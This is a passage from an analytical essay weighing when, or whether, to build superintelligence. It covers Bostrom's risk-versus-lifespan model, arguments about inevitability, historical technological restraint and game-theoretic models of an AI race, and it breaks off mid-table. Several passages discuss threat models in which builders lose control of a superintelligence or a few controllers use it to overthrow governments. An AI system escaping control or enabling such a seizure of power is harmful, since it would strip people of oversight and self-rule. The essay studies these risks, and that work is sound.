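The argument about the poor depends on whether the treatments reach them. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that everyone in the model gets the longer life, when the rich might keep it for themselves. Suppose only a tenth of people got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40. Average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and a risk of up to 77% would still pass Bostrom's first test, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit. This may be too pessimistic, since medicines usually become cheaper, but anyone who defends a fast launch on behalf of the poor needs some assurance that the poor will share in the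 results.

### What a refusal has to assume

The same formula applies to a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. With x at zero, refusing it is better only if q₁/q₀ is less than m₁/m₀, which in the 1,400-year case is 40/1,400, or about 3%. A status quo advocate who refused would have to prefer one month of her present life to nearly three years of the new one. That preference is hard to believe if people in the new life are healthy and have their friends around them, even if nobody needs their work.

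| Life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk if life is equally good | Refuse at zero risk if a new year is worth less than | Refuse at 20% risk if a new year is worth less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 3% of a year now | 4% |
| 1,400 years, with each later year counting 3% less | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 83% |

Her case looks much better in the other two rows. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to her life, she can reasonably refuse it as long as she thinks a year without the work and standing that gave her life its purpose would be worth less than two-thirds of a year now. If there is also a 20% risk of disaster, she can refuse it if she thinks such a year would be worth less than five-sixths of a year now. The middle row shows how much of the 97% comes from the distant future. At a discount of 3% a year, a year of life a century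 from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so most of the 1,400 years hardly matter. Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about one's own later years just because they are later, but many people do.

She could also deny that more years are better. On what Bostrom calls the *full cup* view, a human life is full at about seventy, and further years add almost nothing. If this is right, the launch offers far less, since its main attraction is extra life. It also becomes a worse bet for the young, who would risk valuable years to gain mostly years that add little. The old no longer have a strong claim to be saved, because their lives are already full. Bostrom accepts that people who held this view should wait significantly longer.

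He replies that the view gets its appeal from what old age is like now. People at eighty are often ill, lonely or in pain, and their friends have died. If they had their health and friends back, it is hard to see why their lives should stop being worth extending merely because seventy years had passed. Even under present conditions, many old people disagree with the full-cup view. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those still alive a year later would give up even less.

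This is a good answer to anyone who sets the limit at seventy, but patients who want to keep most of the coming year may or may not want the next ten centuries. The advocate's bigger difficulty is that the full cup justifies only indifference to a longer life. It gives her no reason to refuse one at zero risk, unless the years before seventy would also be worse. A woman who has had enough at seventy can decline treatment without stopping her neighbour from having it. H.F.'s world keeps everyone's life under about 100 years, and imposing that limit on people who haven't had enough requires a justification.

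H.F.'s limit also makes waiting more harmful. If ordinary medicine greatly slowed ageing, people could delay superintelligence for a long time and still live to see it. Bostrom calculates that if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm people no more than a delay of under ten years does now. An advocate who welcomed longer lives could therefore make a stronger case for delay than one who wanted everyone to keep dying at the usual age. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, which several readers thought was a serious omission.

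### What life-years leave out

A count of people's own life-years leaves out other things they want. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in a comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that they do, but replied that AI could explain the world better and that most technology is already a black box to most people. That is true, but today there are still people who understand how the technology works.

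Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. Another reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their sake. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and by my own calculation from the same formula, humanity's chance of extinction would fall from about 19% to about 6%. When people would give up half their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case. The short delays in Bostrom's tables therefore depend on the assumption that people care only about their own lives, and even such people would lose fairly little by waiting much longer.

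A further objection is that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in risking human extinction. People in 1700 had fewer years left to lose than we do. If someone had offered them a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance that everyone would die, they should have accepted according to the formula, and if they had, almost certainly none of us would exist. On a strict person-affecting view, that is no loss to us, because we would never have existed to miss anything. Most people will take this as a reason to reject the strict view, at least for decisions about the whole species.

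The model also has no outcome worse than death. Some of the LessWrong readers feared that a few people who controlled superintelligence would keep everyone else in servitude, with no hope of escape. If such lives are worse than no life, a failed launch has negative value, and the acceptable risk is lower. How much lower depends on how likely that outcome is, which nobody in the discussion could say.

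Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom, is angrier in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks ordinary people would find it mad to be asked what chance of everyone's death they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that it would be paternalistic to tell them they have misunderstood their own interests. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the surgery comparison the patient decides, and Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can work out what a choice would do for people without settling who should make it. That seems right, but it means a company can't treat the calculation as permission to go ahead.

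Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets him publish reckless recommendations and disown them afterwards. The charge is partly unfair. Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He told readers that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, only as a possible part of a more complex view, and he asked them not to fixate on the numbers. He also lists many ways a real pause could backfire. But he writes without any such qualification that the appropriate comparison is surgery, not Russian roulette, and readers are more likely to remember that than the subtitle.

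### Everyone who might ever live

On an impersonal view, the good of possible future people also counts, so never building superintelligence would mean losing an enormous amount of good. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated how many people there could be if humanity spread through the part of the universe it can reach. Suppose about 10²⁰ stars are within reach, a tenth of them have a habitable planet, and each planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, that makes about 10³⁵ human lives. If people instead used the stars' energy to run minds on computers, the figure would be at least 10⁵⁸.

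H.F.'s world, with eight to ten billion people at a time for 10,000 years, would contain about 10¹² lives, a tiny fraction of 10³⁵. Bostrom calls the loss *astronomical waste*. In 2013 he also classed permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops its technology much further, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. On that definition, H.F. is asking for an existential catastrophe, although nobody in that world would have to suffer from it or even notice it.

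The two estimates differ by a factor of 10²³, and the whole difference depends on whether a computer can be conscious. If it can't, the digital future contains no lives, and the largest possible future is one that ordinary humans might reach without uploading anybody. They might also reach it without superintelligence, though more slowly. An advocate who wants to keep human nature could favour settling other planets, and would then lose much less of what matters on the impersonal view than H.F. would.

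She can also reject the view. A person who never comes into existence isn't deprived of anything, and a couple who decide against a fourth child haven't wronged anyone. But someone who gives future people no weight at all must also accept that nothing would be lost if everyone alive chose to have no children and lived out a happy life. Few people who love the present world and want it to continue could accept that. The status quo advocate probably needs to give future people some weight, but much less than it would take for 10³⁵ lives to decide the question.

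The same view that makes stagnation a catastrophe can also support a very long delay. If humanity's future would otherwise last a billion years, then adding one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as waiting ten million years. Bostrom made this point in *Astronomical Waste* in 2003. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against the belief that AI can't be judged like housing policy or medicine because it threatens humanity's whole future, a belief it traces to Bostrom's essay. Rejecting that belief also means rejecting a main reason for patience.

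On this view, delay does little harm only if it ends. Suppose launching now gives an 80% chance of a good future, and a pause would raise that to 90%. If the pause has more than about an 11% chance of becoming permanent, it does more harm than good, because a permanent pause forfeits nearly as much as extinction would. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that people never build AGI at more than 1%, but at less than 10% if building it isn't especially hard and civilisation lasts a few more decades. At those odds, the pause would be barely worthwhile.

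### The risks of standing still

On the impersonal view, waiting would sacrifice almost nothing if the world were otherwise safe. In a 2021 model that Bostrom summarises, D. Binder compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the chance that something else destroys humanity first. By his rule, people should stop waiting once another year's delay would raise the chance of a successful launch by a proportion no greater than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Bostrom's rule is almost the same, but it applies to the individual instead of the species.

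The change greatly lengthens the recommended wait. If the risk from AI again starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, Bostrom's average person, who has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, should wait eight months. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, humanity should wait 29 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. If that chance is 0.7%, the figure reached earlier by counting all of Alexander's disasters, the wait is about 11 years. People who want a pause of a decade or more therefore have a good argument on the impersonal view, even if they expect superintelligence to be wonderful. But if other dangers never go away, a launch is always right eventually, however risky, because otherwise something else is certain to destroy humanity.

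Economists have gone further and argued that faster growth can itself make people safer. Bostrom describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would raise the danger for a while but shorten the whole period. If the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is, people who get through each dangerous stage twice as fast face its danger for half as long. On that assumption, stopping partway is the worst choice, because the danger continues for as long as people stay there.

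This applies to dangers that build up with time, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, but much less to a danger that comes from taking a particular step. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone when people launch it, launching it in half the time doesn't halve that chance, and leaves less time to reduce it. Governments can also reduce the danger at a given level of technology without inventing anything, for example by cutting the number of warheads or watching for new pathogens. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and a capability ceiling could leave room for that.

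The astronomical numbers also depend on the hope of a safer future. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, if the danger stays high in every century, humanity won't last long enough for the distant future to be worth much. At a constant 50% a century, it could expect to survive only about another 144 years, and avoiding one disaster would mostly give it time until the next. So people who appeal to 10³⁵ lives must believe that the danger will soon fall to almost nothing, and many of them expect superintelligence to reduce it.

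The advocate also needs the yearly chance of extinction to fall. For humanity to have even odds of lasting H.F.'s 10,000 years, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 14,000, a hundredth of that 0.7%. A world that has stopped inventing more powerful weapons might well become safer than ours, but it would still have to control its existing weapons for far longer than any government has lasted.

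## Whether powerful AI is inevitable

Working out the best date to launch superintelligence is pointless if nobody can delay the launch, and many people in the AI industry talk as though nobody can. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argues that people who ban some technologies and hurry others may put barriers in the stream's way but only delay its arrival at the bottom. Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate all human work, founded by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who called Yudkowsky and Soares's stories unfalsifiable. That aim gives the company an obvious motive for believing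 that nobody could stop it, but it might still be right.

### Some day, or soon whatever anyone does

Given enough time, almost anything will happen. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, points out that even human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. People probably won't be the most intelligent beings in the universe a million years from now, and some conclude from this that we may as well build superintelligence today. Borretti compares them to a man who reasons that since he will die some day, he may as well die now. He suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. For example, someone might claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable.

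Superintelligence can be almost certain to arrive eventually and still be unlikely to arrive in the next few decades. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody builds it. The chance that somebody has built it after n years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after ten years, 63% after a century and more than 99.99% after a thousand years. A person with 40 years left to live would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing it.

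A date doesn't distinguish a claim of inevitability from an ordinary forecast, since forecasts have dates too. Let B be the event that somebody builds superintelligence within n years. A forecaster who is sure of B means that P(B) is close to 1, given what people will probably do. Calling B inevitable is a stronger claim, that P(B | a) is close to 1 for every course of action a that people could take. A forecaster can be sure of B without thinking it inevitable, just as a doctor can be sure that a patient will go on smoking even though the patient could stop.

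AI's builders together, or the governments above them, may have a choice about superintelligence even if no single engineer or company does. If one engineer resigns, superintelligence is about as likely as before, and if OpenAI closed tomorrow, its rivals would carry on. Carl Shulman, a researcher who opposes a pause by one country alone, agrees that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from racing if they believed the danger was serious and wanted to make it a priority. He was commenting on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), an essay that argues against inevitability.

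Someone who wants a pause of a few decades only has to show that superintelligence isn't inevitable in that time. Over H.F.'s 10,000 years, even a tiny yearly chance of somebody building it would add up, so Borretti's distinction helps H.F. much less than it helps a supporter of a long pause.

### What continued research would bring

The best-known statement of the long-run claim is Bostrom's 2009 *technological completion conjecture*. He proposed that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that they could get from any technology allowed by physical laws and the available materials.

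His reason is that neglecting a technology rarely prevents it permanently. People may reach the same capability by another route, or progress elsewhere may make the neglected technology easy to develop. Neural networks, the method behind today's AI, are an example. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), suggests that they may have arrived decades late because early money and attention went to a rival approach. Meanwhile, companies were making ever faster chips for video games, and by 2012 researchers could train a record-breaking image-recognition network on two gaming cards.

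Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be possible in principle but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A status quo advocate hopes for the second kind of exception. Otherwise she would have to make the conjecture's condition false by stopping all research, which would also end the ordinary medical progress she was counting on to replace AI's cures.

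The conjecture contains no date, so it doesn't support a claim about the next ten years. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it. Scientists can clone monkeys and could probably clone a person, but as far as anyone knows, no cloned child has been born. People could likewise know how to build a superintelligence without building one, though they would have to refrain for as long as they wanted to keep their way of life.

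### Profit and competition

To get from "some day" to "soon, whatever anyone does", people usually appeal to profit and competition. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible, with methods that are already in use or not far off.
2. It would be so valuable that anyone able to build it would want to.
3. So many separate groups can build it, or soon will, that nobody could stop them all.
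4. A group that abstains will lose out to those that don't, until it gives in or no longer matters.

If all four are true, somebody will build superintelligence within a few years whatever anyone else does.

Borretti rejects the conclusion but thinks it is reasonable to believe that superintelligence is possible. Evolution made brains in small steps and couldn't plan ahead as engineers can, so it would be surprising if brains were the best thinking machines physics allows. He notes that in about five years AI went from barely writing a coherent sentence to carrying out cybercrime on its own. Present methods may still fall short of superintelligence, but an advocate of the status quo would be unwise to count on that after the progress of 2026.

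The value of superintelligence depends on what it would do. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) observes that nobody feels pressure to build a machine that is worthless to its owner. A superintelligence that killed whoever switched it on would be worse than worthless, and people would build it only by mistake. Barnett, commenting on Sharpe's essay, argues that the AI companies' founders and staff would die in a catastrophe with everyone else, and that the benefits of AI will spread well beyond the company that first builds it. He concludes that those who press ahead simply judge the risks and benefits differently. Differing judgments can't be the full explanation, since a founder who expects a vast fortune has more to gain than a bus driver, while both risk losing their lives. But to the extent that Barnett is right, better evidence of danger would slow the builders down.

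A superintelligence that worked as intended would be worth an enormous amount to its owners and probably to most other people. Status quo advocates want to turn it down too, so Grace's point about worthless machines doesn't help them. They need examples of people passing up things of real value.

Grace gives examples of valuable technologies that people were slow to pursue. America's drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, puts the value of deliberately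 cooling the climate (geoengineering) at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and nobody has yet done it on a large scale. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. The examples show that being valuable isn't enough to get a technology built quickly. But people did eventually develop penicillin, and the ban on the vaccine trials ended, as Mechanize would have predicted.

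The weakest premise is that too many groups can build superintelligence for anyone to stop them. Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in San Francisco, and each has to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. They use the same methods and hire from the same small group of people, who keep moving between them. Only the United States and China are in the race. By contrast, Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all once wanted nuclear weapons, and even North Korea has managed to build them. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. Google and the leading Chinese companies belong on the list too, but the list would still be short, and an industry that needs so much money, electricity and specialised hardware is easier to stop than most. This may change if later methods need much less computing power. Borretti also thinks these companies have little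 political power to resist regulation, which is harder to believe of firms with that much to spend.

The remaining claim is that those who abstain lose out. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave an account of how this happens in 2015. He was trying to settle an old dispute. Some earlier scholars had written as if technology had a will of its own, while later historians studied particular inventions and found people with rival ideas making choices, many of which led nowhere. Dafoe thinks both were partly right, because choices that look open in a single workshop or decade can still add up to a pattern over centuries. He calls the mechanism behind this pattern *military–economic adaptationism*.

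When one group adopts a new technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals can either copy it or gradually lose land, customers or soldiers to it. Either way, after enough time most of the world's people live in groups that use the technology, even if nearly all of them would have preferred that nobody did. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology only makes a change possible, and military and economic competition forces people to adopt it. Farming may have spread this way, although the typical person's health and welfare probably got worse after its invention. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be another case.

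Dafoe's account explains why a technology spreads once somebody has it. It is less useful for predicting when somebody will first build one, and it depends on rivalry. Nobody loses by abstaining if one government rules everyone who matters, or if rivals have agreed to hold back and can check on one another. Kulveit makes this objection to Mechanize. He says humanity isn't a very coordinated agent now but could become better coordinated, and a civilisation that acted on purpose could choose among technologies. If so, whether superintelligence is inevitable depends largely on whether rival states could agree to stop.

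### Believing that it will happen

People made confident predictions about where technology was heading before computers existed. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams used the rate at which coal output was doubling to calculate that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added competition to the argument, predicting that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligence. Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this history in *Making AI Inevitable* and argue that believing superintelligence is inevitable creates pressure to build it first. People who are sure that somebody will build it have a reason to want it to be them, and when they hurry, others see a race and hurry too.

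Borretti finds the belief that superintelligence is inevitable in several groups. Executives think it is coming, so they had better build it first and build it well. Security officials think America has to beat China to it. Many safety researchers look for a way to make superintelligence go right, and he suspects that most would keep looking even if they found there was none, rather than campaign to stop it.

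The atomic bomb shows how much a mistaken belief of this kind can matter. Many of the scientists who worked on it did so because they feared that Germany would have one first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near it, but only Joseph Rotblat is famous for leaving for that reason. The others had developed other motives, including the war with Japan and the wish to see whether the bomb would work.

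Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who held that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. This doesn't show that the belief is false. Some people say that talk of inevitability robs citizens of their agency. Dafoe answers that a naive picture of what is possible wastes citizens' effort, because in some situations the system resists change as hard as anyone pushes for it. That is good advice for choosing where to push. On his account, the most useful place would be the competition between the companies building AI, since one company that gave up alone would mostly lose its customers to the others.

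### What people have given up

Almost thirty years ago, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Britain and dozens of other countries then made it illegal to clone a person. The United States still has no federal law against it, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding, so much of the restraint comes from the disapproval of doctors and scientists. That restraint seems to have held everywhere. But hardly anyone wants a cloned child, and the method fails so often that a clinic offering it would risk disaster.

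The worldwide restraint on editing genes that children will pass on has already been broken once. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV, and a third child followed. Chinese rules already forbade this, and He Jiankui had worked largely in secret. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made such work a specific criminal offence. By 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth, though American start-ups were raising money to research the method. Grace is impressed that countries with such different cultures held back without any explicit agreement, even though editing might make them more competitive. But the three edited children did not change anyone else's way of life, whereas a superintelligence that one group built in secret might change everyone's. A single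 violation could therefore make a ban on AI a complete failure, even if a ban on editing embryos could still count as a success after one.

Governments have given up biological weapons by treaty. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. A convention against developing or stockpiling them came into force in 1975 and now covers nearly every country, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which with related institutes employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The treaty failed as a test of whether a great power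 will keep a promise that nobody can check. It may still have made biological weapons rarer and more shameful, and no state has openly used them in war since.

Some countries have refused nuclear power, at greater expense, and Mechanize names it, along with cloning, as an obvious objection to its own view. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. American utilities ordered no new ones for about thirty years after 1978, though rising costs were as much a reason as fear of accidents. Each government could enforce its decision easily, since nobody can hide a power station. But France and China kept building reactors, so the technology never disappeared. The American refusal is now weakening, partly because of AI. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, so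 that its owner could restart it to supply data centres.

Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Britain and France flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, at fares that few people could afford, and no other supersonic airliner has replaced it. The American ban closed off many of Concorde's possible routes, but the aircraft also burned so much fuel that it might have failed without the ban. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

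The most complete success is the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mostly gases for refrigerators and spray cans. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country in the world later joined. Rich countries stopped making the main gases, called CFCs, by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them change. Members also restricted trade in the gases with non-members, so staying out was costly. When emissions of one banned gas began to rise again after 2012, scientists detected the rise by measuring the air and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. But manufacturers had found substitutes for the gases, so people could keep their refrigerators. The Cosmos Institute, replying to Mechanize, wants an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a kind of transformative AI that would keep the future human. Narrow AI might be a partial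 substitute in medicine, but it is hard to think of one that would reassure a government whose rival had superintelligence.

Defenders of restraint also cite Tokugawa Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early 1600s, its government licensed gunsmiths and kept production low for about 250 years. This was a system of controls rather than a ban, as Maas calls it, since later historians have found that many villagers kept guns to drive animals from their crops. The controls held while the Tokugawa had no serious rival at home and few visitors from abroad. American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan soon rearmed. Dafoe's account would predict this pattern.

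### How AI compares

| What people held back | Expected profit | Military use | How easily outsiders can see it | Who could build it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human cloning | Small | None | Hard to see before a birth | Many laboratories |
| Heritable gene editing | Modest so far | Slight | Hard to see before a birth | Many laboratories |
| Biological weapons | Almost none for companies | Real, but the germs are hard to control | Very hard to see | Dozens of states |
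| Nuclear power | Large, if costs stay down | Indirect, through fuel and skills for bombs | Very easy to see | A few dozen countries |
| Supersonic airliners | Small or negative | Slight | Very easy to see, and to hear | Three or four countries |
| Ozone-depleting gases | Large, but substitutes were available | Slight | Fairly easy, by sampling the air | Chemical companies in many countries |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Small | Great, but with no strong rival nearby | Fairly easy for local officials | Gunsmiths in a few towns |
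| Frontier AI | Very large | Very large | Data centres are easy to see, methods are not | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries |

AI compares badly with the other technologies in the table on profit and military use, which matter most in Dafoe's account, because none of the others combines a very large expected profit with a very large military advantage. The most encouraging feature is the small number of builders, which only supersonic airliners matched. Visibility is mixed, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is about as hard to hide as a power station, but one person can memorise a better training method.

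The atomic bomb is the closest match to powerful AI in military value. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Most never produced a weapon, but nine countries now have the bomb. An ally's weapons often protected the states that gave up, and their restraint limited the bomb's spread but was never likely to eliminate it. Advocates of the status quo need more than limited spread, because a superintelligence in one country could transform life in every country.

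Maas also lists conditions that made it easier for a country to give up a technology on its own: development was long and uncertain, with nothing to sell along the way; a single institution controlled the work; and the public disliked the idea. In 2022 he judged that these conditions were weak or missing for AI. Public dislike of AI has since become much stronger, at least in the United States. But AI companies already have paying customers, so they earn money at each step towards superintelligence, which no maker of bombs or supersonic airliners could do.

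A government has also given up on ambitious AI once. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop machines that think and moved the money to more practical computing. The results had been disappointing, and it is hard to imagine DARPA stopping for that reason today.

### Which cases people remember

Maas thinks people underestimate how common technological restraint is, because inventions that nobody built leave few traces. The atomic bomb is famous, but few people remember Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. When someone does bring up such a case, others tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it could. For instance, Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times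 as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built, and few people now see that as a decision.

Maas's *No True Scotland* finds a similar bias in arguments about the distant past. People who think that all civilisations follow the same technological path may count only societies with cities, writing and stone monuments as civilisations, in which case the similarities among those societies don't show that there is only one path. Even very large achievements can vanish from the record. Wooden towers in what is now Peshawar dwarfed almost anything in Rome until lightning burned them down. This is a good reason to doubt that there is only one path, but it has less bearing on superintelligence, because today's builders know one another's methods and are already on the same path.

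There are biases in the other direction too. A researcher who goes looking for restraint will find it in cases that had more to do with cost or office politics. Maas has collected about 160 candidates and says that many of them need much more analysis. One is the early electric car, which he says lost ground because Americans found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries seem a likelier reason. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) includes cases where people merely hesitated. Secret breaches can also make restraint look more successful than it was. A list of successes drawn up in 1985 might well have included the Soviet Union's compliance with the ban on biological weapons, which it was secretly violating.

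AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. A case counts only if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harm that would not directly fall on them. Few of the famous refusals pass easily. The Tokugawa had good reasons of their own to keep guns away from possible rebels, Nixon gave up a weapon he had little use for, and Concorde's rivals would probably have lost money. Geoengineering and human gene editing fit the test better, though nobody knows how much either would be worth. The test is stricter than necessary for AI, since people who thought superintelligence might kill them or make them powerless would have selfish reasons to refuse it.

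Many cases may have been forgotten, but in no known case did every capable country give up something that promised both great wealth and military supremacy. The known cases do show that governments can hold back useful technologies for decades, sometimes without a treaty, and that people at the time often expected them to fail. It would be wrong to call superintelligence inevitable within ten or twenty years, because it has so few builders that Washington and Beijing could probably prevent it if both wanted to. They may still not do so. There is no precedent for H.F.'s 10,000 years, since the longest of these refusals lasted about 250 years and ended when a stronger country's ships arrived.

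## Whether rival states could agree to stop

People who doubt that Washington and Beijing will prevent superintelligence usually accept that they could, but doubt that either government would stop without knowing that the other had stopped too. "If we stop, they won't" is probably the most common objection to a halt, and it rests on a claim about what is best for each government. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, is one way to check that claim.

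### Temptation and mistrust

A government's *best reply* is the choice that serves it best, given what its rival does. An outcome is *stable* if each government's choice is a best reply to the other's, so that neither would gain by changing its choice alone.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a *prisoner's dilemma* to show how supporters of a race see the situation. If neither country races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival stops (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Promising to stop doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

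Now suppose that racing alone brings only 2.5. A country then does best to stop if its rival stops, but still does best to race if its rival races. This is a *trust dilemma* with two stable outcomes: both countries stop or both race. Both prefer to stop, and each would keep its promise if it believed that the other would.

Much therefore depends on whether a country that raced alone would come out ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it, partly because a rival could steal the leader's model or attack its data centres before the lead became decisive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other. They argue that a nuclear-armed rival would then have a reason to attack before the project was finished. The builders might also lose control of a system stronger than every army, and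 even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. They conclude that the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race too dangerous.

A trust dilemma can still end in a race. In one example, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, taking a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%, and that estimate depends on how well each country can check on the other.

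### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

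If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level s of μ/(e × n), capped at 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity e in the two-team case reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the two bitter rivals can see each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions. This is an argument against inspections, since inspectors would learn how advanced each side was. But the teams in the model can't agree to stop, so it leaves out the main benefit of inspections.

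It also leaves out the usual reason for stopping, which is that a disaster could be worse than losing to even the bitterest rival, because it assigns both outcomes a value of 0.

### When pausing is the best reply

Roussel and colleagues, writing in May 2026, remove that limit. In their model two states each choose to race or pause, and four quantities determine which is better:

- The *capability gap*, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard. It is zero when they are equal.
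- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, C, uses the same units. If C is 5, a catastrophe is worth −5 to both states, whichever of them caused it.
- The *uncertainty*, σ, determines how far luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it.

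A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its safety level is 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and gains speed in return. If s is a state's own safety level and r its rival's, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

Take two equal states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses has a chance of about 82%. The payoffs to either state are then:

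| The state's choice | Rival pauses, C = 1 | Rival races, C = 1 | Rival pauses, C = 5 | Rival races, C = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.33 |

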